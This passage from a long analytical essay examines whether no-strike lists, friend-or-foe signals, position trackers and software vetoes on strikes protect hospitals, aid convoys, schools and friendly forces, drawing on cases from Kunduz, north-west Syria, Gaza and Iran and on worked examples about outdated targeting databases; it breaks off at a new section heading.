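In Syria, the UN's humanitarian office collected the coordinates of hospitals and other civilian sites from aid groups and passed them to Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition. Attacks on these sites continued. In 2019, the UN Secretary-General set up a board of inquiry to examine several incidents in the north-west that damaged sites on the list or supported by the UN.

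The board's public summary, released in April 2020, found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out several of the attacks. It did not name Russia, Syria's main ally in the air war, or claim that an attacker had used the list to choose targets. Some Syrian medical workers suspected that attackers had done so and regretted handing over their coordinates. The evidence does not show whether the list helped attackers find hospitals or merely failed to deter them.

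A better database would not have solved this problem, because the UN could supply the coordinates but could not make an air force load them into its software or stop a commander from removing them. A hard veto blocks only strikes that the armed force itself wants to avoid, so it is useful mainly against mistakes.

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three World Central Kitchen cars in Gaza one after another, killing seven aid workers, although the Israeli army had agreed to the convoy's journey. The cars had just left a food warehouse. According to the army's inquiry, officers thought that Hamas gunmen were in the cars and did not know that the vehicles were part of the approved plan. The logos on the roofs did not show up on the drone's camera in the dark. The army called the attack a grave mistake that violated its procedures, and dismissed two officers.

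The organisation had notified the army, but the details did not reach the officers who ordered the strikes. This resembles Kunduz more than Syria. The details also concerned a moving convoy, which a list of buildings cannot include. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car travels five kilometres in ten minutes, so a veto would have needed the convoy's current position.

Officers who believed that gunmen had taken over the cars might still have overridden such a veto by arguing that the cars had lost their protection. But to lift it, somebody would have had to learn that the cars belonged to World Central Kitchen, and perhaps telephone the organisation, before the first missile hit.

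### Do the lists reduce harm?

Armed forces know, or could find out, how often checking a target against the no-strike list led them to cancel or change a strike, but no public count appears to exist. As with friend identification, a count would also include strikes that an officer would have stopped without the list.

The rarity of attacks on protected places is only weak evidence that no-strike lists work. In the war with Iran, the UN mission examined two strikes in detail, one on the school at Minab and one on a sports hall in Lamerd, which the United States denies carrying out. The mission did not look at every strike, so two out of more than 13,000 targets is not the error rate. Even a low error rate would not show that the list worked, because target staff look for military objects and would avoid most schools without a list.

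Much more research exists on civilian harm in the battles of Mosul and Raqqa in 2016 and 2017. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five coalition strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. In about half of these cases, they found no sign of an ISIS target nearby. Amnesty International and Airwars attributed more than 1,600 civilian deaths in Raqqa to the coalition.

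These figures are weak evidence about no-strike lists in particular, because many of the victims died in ordinary houses, which the core search for an American list does not cover. A list could have protected every hospital in Raqqa while families died in apartment blocks. The studies are still evidence against any claim that a working list means few civilians die.

The evidence for broader restrictions is somewhat better. In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, limited air strikes on houses. The UN attributed 596 civilian deaths to international and Afghan government forces that year, 28 per cent fewer than the 828 in 2008. The number of foreign troops was rising, which would normally be expected to increase the harm. Rules like this can plausibly reduce deaths, but the order covered only half the year, and commanders changed other tactics too.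 It also applied to houses whether or not anyone had listed them, so the fall does not show that no-strike lists reduce deaths.

Simply comparing listed hospitals with unlisted ones could easily give the wrong answer, because aid groups have the strongest reason to report the hospitals in the most danger. In the invented example below, being on the list halves the risk everywhere.

| Area | Listed hospitals | Of these, hit | Unlisted hospitals | Of these, hit |
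|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the front | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Far from the front | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| Total | 180 | 9 (5%) | 920 | 22 (2.4%) |

In the totals, listed hospitals are twice as likely to be hit as unlisted ones, even though the list has protected them in both areas. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that attackers were using the list to find hospitals.

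A fair comparison of listed and unlisted hospitals would match them by date and distance from the fighting. It would also separate deliberate hits on the building from damage by bombs aimed next door, which the no-strike check does not address. Comparing the same hospital before and after its listing would not be enough, because aid groups often report a site when the fighting approaches. Paperwork delays might allow a better comparison. If two similar hospitals applied in the same week and one waited a month for approval, any difference in how often they were hit during that month would be due mostly to the list.

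Outsiders cannot compare damage with the no-strike list for American operations, because the list is classified. They can map damage from satellite images, but they do not know which of the damaged buildings were on the list. The military could make the comparison itself and publish only the rates of damage.

Exercises could test no-strike lists as well as friend identification. Organisers could include protected sites among the proposed targets, give half the planning teams the no-strike layer on their maps, and count how many of those sites each half approved. Some of the sites would need wrong codes, like the one at Minab. Otherwise the exercise would test only how well teams use a correct list, and would overstate how much protection the lists give in a real war.

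### The six cases compared

Kunduz is the best case for a binding veto. In Belgrade and at Minab, the program would have run correctly and approved the strike.

| Strike | Was the place on the list? | Did the check run? | Would a binding software veto have stopped the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | Only at its old address | Yes, and it found no conflict | No |
| Red Cross warehouses, Kabul, 2001 | Unclear, though the Red Cross had reported them | Not public | Only if the entries existed and planners had not consulted them |
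| MSF hospital, Kunduz, 2015 | Yes | No; headquarters had the list but did not notice the match | Probably, if the list was loaded on the aircraft or headquarters could warn the crew in time |
| Notified sites, north-west Syria, 2019 | Yes, on the UN's list | Not public | Only if the attacker had installed the veto and left it on |
| World Central Kitchen convoy, Gaza, 2024 | The army had approved the journey, but a list of fixed sites could not hold a convoy | The officers who ordered the strikes did not have the details | Only with the convoy's current position, and if nobody lifted the block |
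| School, Minab, 2026 | Apparently not, because the database recorded it as military | Not public | No, but a block on targets without recent imagery might have |

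## Who is friendly or protected but cannot send a signal?

The World Central Kitchen cars carried logos as a signal, but the drone's camera did not pick them up. Some friendly forces send no usable signal. An infantryman has no transponder, an ally's transponder may use different keys, and a small drone may be too light to carry one. A veto on firing at anything that answers as a friend protects none of them, so armed forces and the Red Cross have looked for other signals.

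### Soldiers and vehicles on the ground

Ground forces have the most to gain from a signal. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001) reports that in 61 per cent of American friendly-fire incidents in the 1991 Gulf War, ground forces fired on one another, and in 36 per cent aircraft fired on ground forces. Ground fire at aircraft, which aircraft transponders are meant to prevent, made up 3 per cent.

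During that war, coalition crews put fluorescent orange panels on their vehicles, but dust and smoke often hid the panels, according to the Canadian defence research report *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011). Crews also fitted infrared beacons for friendly pilots to see. One type had a collar that hid the light from enemy troops on the ground but weakened the signal to pilots. Another had no collar, so anyone nearby with the right sensor could see it. Bryant and Smith judge all these measures "only marginally effective".

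The US Army then developed an IFF system for vehicles, the Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS). When a gunner measured the distance to a target with a laser, the system sent an encrypted query towards it by millimetre-wave radio. A friendly vehicle with the same equipment replied, and a light came on in the gunner's sight. If no reply came, a recorded voice told the gunner that the target was "unknown". The exchange took less than a second and worked between ground vehicles up to 5.5 kilometres apart.

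The Army could not find the money for the system. By 2000 it had committed 132.4 million dollars, and it planned to spend another 86.5 million to finish development and buy 1,169 sets for one division. It wanted 16,414 sets in all, which required a further 918.5 million dollars it had not budgeted, or about 56,000 dollars per set. Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon's inspector general urged the Army to halt production until it could show that the system was affordable. StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2001) reported that the Army cancelled the system in December 2001, along with 16 other programmes, to pay for a new kind of force.

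Buying only some of the sets would have given the Army much less than a proportional share of the benefit. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (1995) had pointed out that such a system identifies only friends with compatible, working equipment, so both vehicles in an encounter need it. If half the vehicles had sets and met at random, the system would work in a quarter of encounters. With 1,169 sets spread over 16,414 vehicles, it would work in about one in 200. Concentrating the sets in one division would help inside that division, but not along its edges, where it fights beside other units and confusion is likely.

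The same calculation gives each country a reason to wait for the others. A successor to BCIS followed a NATO standard so that allied vehicles could answer one another, but a budget document from February 2005 shows that the Army was still looking for ways to make it cheaper. The British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in its *Twenty-First Report* of 2007 that Britain had delayed its own purchase for six years while waiting for allies to decide. StrategyPage (2013), a news site and not a strong source, reported that no army had yet adopted any of the electronic devices meant to protect ground troops from friendly fire. It also mentioned a technique based on Mode 5 that had worked in tests but might never enter service.

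### Where a friend was a minute ago

Armies have bought position trackers. In the American system, Blue Force Tracking, each vehicle finds its own position by GPS and reports it by satellite, and the other vehicles show it as an icon on a screen. The vehicles don't need line of sight to each other, and the equipment is comparatively cheap.

The reports are usually several minutes old by the time anyone sees them, according to Bryant and Smith. In Defense One's *Blue Force Tracking system's next gen comes closer to real time* (2008), an Army official in charge of the version for aircraft admitted that it did not meet the stated requirement. In a 2011 trial of an improved version, DOT&E saw the icons freeze for 30 seconds to 5 minutes. The system was still useful for its main purpose of showing commanders roughly where their units are.

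Bryant and Smith tested how a much shorter lag affects a person's decision whether to shoot. Their volunteers, defence laboratory staff, students and others from nearby universities, guarded a checkpoint in a modified computer game. Figures appeared one at a time, and players were to shoot only the enemies. Players had a light on the rifle that identified friends, a hand-held tracker, or no aid. Both aids helped players hit more enemies and fewer friends, and neither was clearly better.

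The researchers then delayed the tracker by ten seconds. Players hit about as many enemies as before but shot significantly more friends, and warning them of the delay did not help. Even when it worked perfectly, the tracker had made players more willing to fire, whereas the rifle light had not. Perhaps players took an empty spot on the map as proof that no friend was there. The game was crude and most players were not soldiers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to combat, but ten seconds is a small fraction of the lag in the real systems.

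Software could correct for the delay more reliably than those players did, because each position report can carry its time. A veto would draw a circle around the reported position and forbid fire inside it, with

radius = position error + (top speed × age of the report)

For a vehicle that can travel at 10 metres a second and a position error of 20 metres:

| Age of the report | Radius of the circle | Area closed to fire |
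|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 120 metres | 0.05 square kilometres |
| 1 minute | 620 metres | 1.2 square kilometres |
| 5 minutes | 3,020 metres | 29 square kilometres |

When a friendly vehicle's position report is out of date, the veto has to cover everywhere the vehicle could have gone since, an area that grows roughly with the square of the delay. This is practical with a ten-second lag, but with a five-minute lag a single vehicle would block strikes across an area the size of a town, and a commander in a battle would switch the veto off. If the software used the last reported position without accounting for its age, it would protect a place the vehicle had left.

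A friend whose tracker has failed has no circle either. In the 2011 trial, the equipment had a 77 per cent chance of completing a three-day mission without an essential failure, against a requirement of 90 per cent. Not every failure would stop the position reports, but it would be unwise to assume that every vehicle in a force of 100 was on the map.

### Allies with different equipment

On 17 September 2018, a Syrian battery fired an S-200 missile during an Israeli air raid near Latakia and hit a Russian Il-20 surveillance aircraft, killing all 15 people aboard. Syria and Russia were fighting on the same side, and the missile was a Soviet design. Russia blamed the Israeli pilots for putting its aircraft in the line of fire, which Israel denied. A week later, Russia's defence minister announced that Syrian command posts would get control systems previously used only by Russian forces, so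 that they could identify all Russian aircraft. This implies that they could not do so reliably before.

An armed force has good reason not to share its keys with allies, because if one ally loses or sells a key, the enemy can answer as a friend to everyone who uses it. Without the key, however, the ally's crews cannot tell a friendly aircraft from an unknown one. The force can instead route its flights away from allied batteries or keep a liaison officer beside each battery commander. Both work only if somebody passes on the flight plans in time. A veto in the battery's software can use a flight plan as easily as a radio reply, but the plan does not account for an aircraft that has had to change course.

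### Small drones

A drone that costs a few hundred dollars and weighs a kilogram or two cannot carry a fighter jet's transponder. In Ukraine, where both armies fly huge numbers of these drones, units at first coordinated flights in chat groups.

Ukraine's remedy is UA DroneID, which Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian organisation of drone specialists, and the software company Cossack Labs built with support from two ministries. According to Odessa Journal's *'Aerorozvidka' and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe*, they launched it and tested it along the entire front in 2023, but did not show it publicly until an exhibition in 2025. It lets units recognise their own drones and coordinate flights in real time. dev.ua says the aim is to connect aircraft from different manufacturers with combat control systems, and eventually to make UA DroneID a standard. This is a plan, and does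 not show how many Ukrainian drones carry the system.

Russia has tried a more conventional design. The state company Rostec began testing a 90-gram transponder that the company says identifies drones up to 100 kilometres away, according to DefenseMirror's *Rostec Begins Testing 'Friend or Foe' System for Drones* (2025). United24 Media's *Russia integrates friend or foe recognition into battlefield drones* adds that the transponder uses the same kind of national protocol as Russia's combat aircraft. Yaroslav Honchar, the head of Aerorozvidka, told Militarnyi in *Russia begins testing IFF system for drones* that its main purpose was probably to keep Russian aircraft and drones from getting in each other's way.

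Partial coverage undermines these systems too. Suppose that half the drones over a stretch of front are friendly, that 60 per cent of the friendly ones carry a working identifier, and that no enemy drone can imitate it. Of every 140 silent drones, 40 are then friendly, so an order to shoot down all silent drones would destroy two friendly drones for every five enemy ones. Some commanders might accept that, since drones are cheap and nobody is aboard, but much less readily if a silent aircraft could be a crewed helicopter.

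Friendly fire can also happen between agencies of one government in peacetime. In February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, that reportedly belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system* (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026) reports that the agencies' joint statement confirmed the military had engaged a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser* (Slayton, 2026) notes that the statement did not name the drone's owner. CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* reports that CBP had not told the Pentagon its aircraft would be there.

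If that is right, a shared list of flights would have been a better safeguard than a transponder, provided CBP had used it. CBS News reported that the same laser system had earlier hit a party balloon that its operators mistook for a drug cartel's drone. No system of signals could have helped, because party balloons don't carry transponders.

### Airliners

Airliners have transponders, but the civil reply is not secret. Military aircraft can send it too, so a crew under threat cannot treat it as proof that an aircraft is civilian.

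On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on its way from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus was sending a civil code, but an operator on the cruiser reported a military Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The US Navy's investigators thought the operator had probably left the interrogator set to the range of Bandar Abbas airport, which military aircraft also used. With that setting, the interrogator could still pick up a reply from an aircraft on the runway as the airliner flew towards the ship.

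The code was probably genuine but belonged to somebody else. The crew had a civil flight schedule, but the airliner had left 27 minutes late, and they did not match the flight to the track. They called on distress frequencies and got no answer.

A hard veto on any track that sent a civil code would have stopped the missiles fired at Flight 655 if the software had used the civil code and ignored the military one. But it would also have let a fighter reach the ship by sending a civil code. A narrower rule might hold fire, unless overridden, when the civil code, route and climb all fit an airliner. The ship's recorded data showed Flight 655 climbing within a civil air corridor, although crew members reported that it was descending. Software reading the altitude directly from the track would not have made that mistake, and a simple check could have given the crew the correct information.

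### Medical aircraft and hospitals

International law provides signals for medical transport. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), who advise the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), write in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that by the 1970s the organisation no longer thought a visual emblem was enough. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, therefore set out light and radio signals in an annex, and certain medical ships and aircraft use them today. For example, medical aircraft can show a flashing blue light, and the parties to a conflict can reserve a transponder code for them.

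A reserved code would make a good input for a hard veto, since software can read it without interpreting a picture. But both sides have to agree on it beforehand and load it, and an unencrypted code is easy to copy. An ambulance or a hospital building usually has only its painted emblem, and how well a camera can see that depends on light, weather and angle. For buildings, notifying armed forces of their position is more dependable.

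The ICRC is also developing a *digital emblem*. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes it as a marker for digital assets, such as the computer systems of hospitals and aid organisations, so that hackers in an armed conflict can recognise them as protected. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026), a draft of the technical design that the ICRC favours, likewise limits the emblem to network-connected infrastructure. A target recommender could not use it to recognise a hospital from the air.

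The digital emblem is not ready even for computers. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, started on it in July 2025 and must finish the requirements, then the architecture, then the protocol, according to the IETF's announcement. ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, an entry in the UN telecommunications agency's work programme, gives January 2028 as the date for a related technical report. The ICRC launched the project's second phase in Geneva on 9 July 2026, according to Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). After the engineers finish, states would still have to write the emblem into law.

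The ICRC wants the design to allow *covert inspection*, meaning that an attacker can check for the emblem without alerting its owner. This would be useful in physical targeting as well, because an attacker who can check secretly has one less reason to skip the check. A pilot can look at a red cross through binoculars without giving anything away, but sending a radio query may reveal that an aircraft is nearby.

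### Why some people choose not to signal

Enemies can often detect a signal meant for friends. The infrared beacons of 1991 raised this worry, and Honchar acknowledges that an identification system can make a drone more visible. BCIS sent its query in a narrow beam, but the friendly vehicle replied in every direction.

Whether a signal is worth the risk depends on how many of an army's deaths come from friendly fire and how many from enemy fire. GAO attributed about 24 of every 100 American deaths in the Gulf War to friendly fire. A beacon that prevented half of those would save 12 lives. If enemy fire caused the other 76 deaths, the beacon would be worth having as long as it increased them by less than about 16 per cent. In a hypothetical war against a stronger enemy, where friendly fire causes 2 deaths in 100, the same beacon would save one life and would stop being worthwhile if it raised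 deaths from enemy fire by much more than 1 per cent. An army that expects such a war has good reason to leave the beacon off, so the lack of a signal would be very weak evidence that someone is not one of its soldiers.

Hospitals also have to choose whether to identify themselves, and some Syrian doctors regretted handing over their coordinates. Critics of the digital emblem quoted by SecurityWeek fear that it would give malicious hackers a list of "soft targets" and that attackers would display it to pass off their own operations as protected. The more often fighters hide behind an emblem, the more readily commanders will disregard it, leaving honest users less protected. The ICRC addresses the first fear partly by letting each authorised user decide when and where to show the emblem. This protects users who have reason to distrust the other side, but an attacker then can't infer anything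 from an emblem's absence.

### What a camera can add

When someone sends no signal, a veto needs some other input. It can use a recent position, a flight plan or a list entry, if one exists. Otherwise it has to rely on recognition from sensor data, usually by a learned model that identifies a tank, a uniform or a red cross in an image.

Few public figures exist on such models, and they go out of date quickly. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers in one American corps could identify a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's algorithms were right about 60 per cent of the time, and under 30 per cent in snow. The models have probably improved a good deal since. But a veto depends on how often the software recognises an ambulance or a friendly vehicle, and that rate can be much higher or lower than the rate for tanks.

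In 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced that an interceptor drone had automated 95 per cent of an attack on a Russian Shahed drone, with a click from a human operator, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. The figure is the share of the process that was automated, not an accuracy rate, which cannot be determined from one successful interception.

In an invented example, a recommender proposes 1,000 vehicles as targets, ten of which are ambulances. A separate model vetoes strikes on any vehicle it recognises as an ambulance. It recognises 90 per cent of ambulances by day and 40 per cent at night, and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for ambulances. The veto therefore saves nine ambulances by day and four at night, and blocks about ten lawful strikes in either case. It is probably worth having at any hour, unless officers start to treat "no ambulance recognised"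 as confirmation that a vehicle is military, which at night would be wrong for six of the ten ambulances.

Recognising a friend is harder than recognising an ambulance, because an image may not show the difference. Bryant and Smith note that friendly, neutral and enemy forces increasingly use similar or identical equipment. Russia and Ukraine both drive Soviet-designed tanks and fly the same commercial drones. Crews on both sides have painted large letters and stripes on their vehicles so that their own side can recognise them, as coalition crews did with orange panels in 1991.

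## How does protected-site data go out of date, and can it be kept current?

A building's database record goes out of date less obviously than a vehicle's last reported position, because the building's use can change while its location stays the same. If a barracks becomes a school, the record changes only when somebody looks at the place, recognises the new use and enters it in the right database. People and services also move, as when families take shelter in a classroom or an aid group moves its clinic to a cheaper building.

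Outdated records cause wrongful vetoes as well as missed ones. If a school closes but stays on the no-strike list, the veto will block an attack on any military unit that moves in.

### How fast a list decays

Suppose that 2 per cent of the sites in a database change use each year and nobody updates the records. After seven years,

share wrong = 1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.13

which is some 1,300 entries in a list of 10,000. After ten years the share is 18 per cent, and after twenty it is 33 per cent. The 2 per cent is invented, but military records do get that old. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that in the mid-2010s some American targeting data for places such as Syria, which had been a low priority, proved to be 10 or 20 years old.

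An average rate of change can mislead the people who plan updates. Suppose a list of 10,000 sites includes 1,000 temporary clinics and shelters, each with a 20 per cent chance of changing use in a year, and the other 9,000 sites never change. That makes 200 changes in the first year, or 2 per cent of the list. Analysts with time to recheck 1,000 records a year would catch nearly all the changes if they rechecked only the temporary sites, but they would reach just a tenth of those sites each year if they worked through the whole list in order.

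Before the 2026 war with Iran, analysts updated the records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites for later, according to a CNN report summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). That order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which move and can shoot back, but it leaves buildings with the oldest records, and civilians may have taken over some of them.

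### A database from the 1980s

The US military keeps its no-strike and target records in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to type in changes. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) reported that MIDB could no longer meet demand. It could not hold all the information that forces needed or use machine learning. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, planned no significant upgrades because it was building a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS).

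DIA began work on MARS in 2018. The system is supposed to take in data automatically, including publicly available information that MIDB does not hold, and to help analysts detect anomalies. Its completion date has slipped repeatedly. ExecutiveGov (2023) reported in November that Scott Berrier, then DIA's director, expected full capability in 2025. Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* later put it in early 2026, when DIA would retire MIDB. In June 2026 both systems were in use and the full move to MARS was years behind schedule. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still named MIDB as the authoritative source.

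Hundreds of other military tools draw on MIDB, and DIA will eventually have to connect them to MARS. Officials told GAO that some of those tools would first need significant and possibly costly modernisation. DIA therefore has to keep MIDB running until none of them depends on it.

The audit does not establish how many of MIDB's records were wrong. Pandemic restrictions also prevented GAO from analysing the MARS programme's classified cost and schedule data. GAO made one recommendation, that DIA plan how to consult the people who would use MARS, and closed it as implemented after DIA issued such a plan in June 2021.

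Replacing MIDB with MARS will not by itself correct old records. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* says that the outdated intelligence on Iran came from both systems. A wrong label copied into a new database is still wrong, and it may look more trustworthy if the software displays the date of the copy instead of the date an analyst last checked the building.

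Information can also reach the military without getting into the targeting database. At least two systems that analysts use to annotate satellite images have historically not been connected to that database, according to the Los Angeles Times. As a result, an analyst's 2019 note about the school at Minab never reached the planners. The April doctrine tells staff not to rely on local databases, but says that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for the many systems involved in targeting.

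Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Joint Staff defines feasible precautions by the information "reasonably available at the time" to those who plan, authorise or carry out an attack. The military had the 2019 note, but it had not reached the planners. Their failure to look for it counts against them if "available" covers whatever they could have found with reasonable effort. A narrower reading, covering only what reached them, would let an armed force gain a legal excuse by leaving its databases unconnected.

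Large updating campaigns do work, but they take a lot of labor and time. Intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the Syrian data by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets there with new satellite pictures and other intelligence. Updating the critical information took more than a year, and a war may start with less warning than that.

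### The 90-day rule

The Joint Staff's 2015 instruction limits the age of images used in a collateral estimate to 90 days, or 180 with an extension, but this limit does not apply to the database of protected sites.

Analysts use these pictures to study the target's surroundings. A recent picture would also show the target itself, so an alert analyst might notice a playground there, but the rule doesn't require anyone to compare the picture with the label.

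A commander may grant the extension only if intelligence shows no sign of change. This condition is met if analysts have looked and found no change, but also if they have not looked, or if one of them recorded a change in a tool that the commander's staff cannot see.

Even 90 days can be a long time in a war. If 2 per cent of the sites in a besieged city changed use every week, about 23 per cent would have changed by the time a picture reached the 90-day age limit.

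The Joint Staff asks for "frequent and routine reviews" of no-strike lists but sets no interval. The minimum contents it specifies for each entry include a code, name, coordinates, record status and the method used to derive the coordinates, but not the date the entry was last checked. A program that reads only those fields could not distinguish a clinic confirmed last week from one confirmed in 2012.

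Another time limit in the instruction applies to hospitals that lose their protection because the enemy uses them. The database at first keeps the hospital code alongside a new hostile one. If the building shows no sign of returning to medical use after 12 months, commands should have the hospital record removed, leaving only the military target. The analytic centre is supposed to keep the removed entry under review. But if doctors came back after that, a search for medical codes would no longer return the building, and it would stay unprotected until the review identified the change.

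### Asking the people in the building

When a clinic moves, its staff know before the move shows up in satellite imagery. *Humanitarian notification* uses this knowledge by having aid organisations and other bodies tell an armed force where their sites are and when they change. The Joint Staff wants commands to keep in active contact with these organisations, because the information they send may otherwise be incomplete or difficult to verify.

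Notification covers only places that someone is able and willing to report. An international aid group may have staff who deal with armies. A school run by an enemy state normally has no foreign organisation to report it, and its government may not want to give an attacker a list of buildings. Notification therefore probably helps aid groups' hospitals and warehouses most, and ordinary schools like the one at Minab least.

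The delay matters more for sites that are open only briefly. Suppose a command takes 14 days to process a report and distribute the new list. A clinic that stays in one place for two years is unlisted for about 2 per cent of that time, but a shelter that opens for 30 days is unlisted for 47 per cent of it. After the shelter closes, its entry will block lawful strikes until somebody cancels it. The Joint Staff suggests recording how long the occupants expect to stay. If an entry included that date and a telephone number, software could remind an officer to call before the date passed, which is much cheaper than ordering a satellite picture.

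The aid group also has to trust that the attacker will not use its coordinates to find the site, and the attacker has to trust that the report is true. Notification put a correct entry for the Kunduz hospital on the American list, but attacks on the notified sites in north-west Syria continued.

### Public maps and new pictures

In June 2026 the Pentagon introduced a project similar to the automatic check against public maps that some targeting experts favour. It uses AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. So far the Pentagon has only announced the project and has not published an error rate.

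An invented example shows why checking targets against public maps is attractive. Of 1,000 proposed targets, 10 are really schools. Public maps show 8 of them. The maps also show a school, clinic or mosque at 5 per cent of the 990 genuine military sites, because the map is out of date or the base has its own mosque. The check then flags about 58 targets. If an analyst needs half an hour for each, the review takes 29 hours and finds eight schools. If the maps showed only three of the ten schools, the review would take about 26 hours, or less than nine for each school found.

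Public maps help mainly because they are independent of MIDB. The parents, teachers and mapping companies who usually add schools to them do not consult it. Their information also goes out of date, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake about the same building. This advantage would shrink in rural areas that few people map.

*Change detection* compares pictures of the same place from different dates. A machine-learning model can search thousands of pairs of pictures for a new fence, gate or painted playground and send the places that look different to an analyst. Used this way, the model only selects which places the analyst checks, so its mistakes either waste the analyst's time or leave a record unchanged.

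Suppose that 200 sites in a list of 10,000 change use in a year, and that a change-detection model detects 140 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 9,800, because of a new roof or a different season. Reviewing all 630 flags at half an hour each would take 315 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for reviewing every site. But the model would miss the other 60 changes, and would probably miss them again the next year, because a barracks that now houses refugees, for example, may look the same from above. Change detection can therefore make rechecks more efficient but can't replace them.

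Detection was not the main problem at Minab, because a person had already noticed the change. CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had also picked up changes at the compound, but that this never reached the main database. This may be the same episode as the analyst's note, described differently. Either way, a better detector would have added another warning outside the main database. A warning matters only if it changes the target's record, for example by marking the label as disputed, and the software holds any strike on a disputed record.

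### Records that expire

Once a site's record passes its *expiry date*, the software blocks strikes on the site until an analyst rechecks the record. The Pentagon had something close to this before the war with Iran. According to Aydogan, alerts in its target-development platform flagged information that needed rechecking, and commanders set the alerts aside. KEYT, a Californian television station that carried CNN's reporting, says they did so for "expediency" and that the strikes they approved included the one that hit the school.

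CNN's sources are unnamed, and American officials neither confirmed nor denied the account. If the account is right, a warning existed and failed because it was advisory. A hard veto would have held the strike until an analyst rechecked the record.

Expiry dates should apply only to records that permit an attack. If entries on the no-strike list lapsed after a year, a hospital would lose its protection whenever analysts were too busy to renew its entry. An old entry should keep blocking strikes until somebody confirms that the place has closed or changed.

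Another invented example gives an estimate of the work that expiry dates create. A command has records of 10,000 military buildings, of which 2 per cent a year turn into schools, clinics or homes. Analysts recheck each record when it falls due, and the due dates are spread evenly over the year. A recheck takes two hours and finds every change. The command has ten analysts who each work 1,500 hours a year, which is enough for 7,500 rechecks.

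| A record expires after | Analyst hours needed per year | Records blocked because nobody has rechecked them | Wrong records still open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (after seven years) | 0 | 0 | about 1,300 |
| 7 years | 2,900 | 0 | about 675 |
| 2 years | 10,000 | 0 | about 200 |
| 1 year | 20,000 | 2,500 | about 75 |
| 3 months | 80,000 | about 8,100 | about 5 |

A shorter limit leaves fewer schools exposed to attack. Below about 16 months, however, the ten analysts can't keep up, and the software starts to block records that are nearly all genuine military targets. Blocking a genuine target is a wrongful veto if the command wants to strike it. The command would need about 53 analysts to apply the three-month limit without a backlog.

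The command could reduce the work by rechecking only the buildings it is about to strike. An attacker who chooses the date of a war can do this in advance for the opening strikes, but keeping up is harder once the war has started. At 340 targets a day, the average in Iran, and two hours per recheck, the work would occupy 85 analysts every day. Moving targets would need some other check because they have no building record. Two hours may be optimistic, since some rechecks would need a new satellite image, which clouds or demand from other users can delay.

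The table's most doubtful assumption is that a recheck finds every change. The later reviews of the school building at Minab did not correct its record. If each recheck caught only half of the wrong records, the two-year limit would leave about 570 schools, clinics and homes open to attack instead of 200. An analyst with a long queue may look at the old label, see nothing alarming and reset the date. The software could make this harder by blocking renewal of a record without a recent picture and a second source, such as a map or a report from someone on the ground. These requirements would further increase the hours needed for rechecks.

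### Staff who look for civilians

Some of this work needs people who are not trying to find targets, such as civilian-harm specialists. Hegseth cut their teams by about 90 per cent. Their programme, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, once had around 200 staff, about 30 of them at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica. The cuts left most commands with at most one adviser, though officials later refilled a few posts to help with the war in Iran.

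No published comparison shows how much harm these specialists prevented, and the Minab case alone is not enough to show that the cuts caused the error. DIA maintained the wrong label, and the specialists did not maintain MIDB.

The military was already short of targeting staff. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told reporters that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017, according to The Decoder. Restoring the civilian-harm posts would therefore not supply the analysts that short expiry dates require. A July 2026 letter on the U.S. Senate website (2026) asked the Pentagon for the complete Minab investigation and a concrete plan to prevent a recurrence.

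Specialists have far more time to check targets before a war than on its first day. Officials said that the pace of the opening attack cut the time for checks, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. If ten people had shared 1,000 targets over one eight-hour shift, they would have had less than five minutes for each. With 60 working days beforehand, they could have spent nearly five hours on each.

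## When is a veto lifted, and what does a wrongful veto cost?

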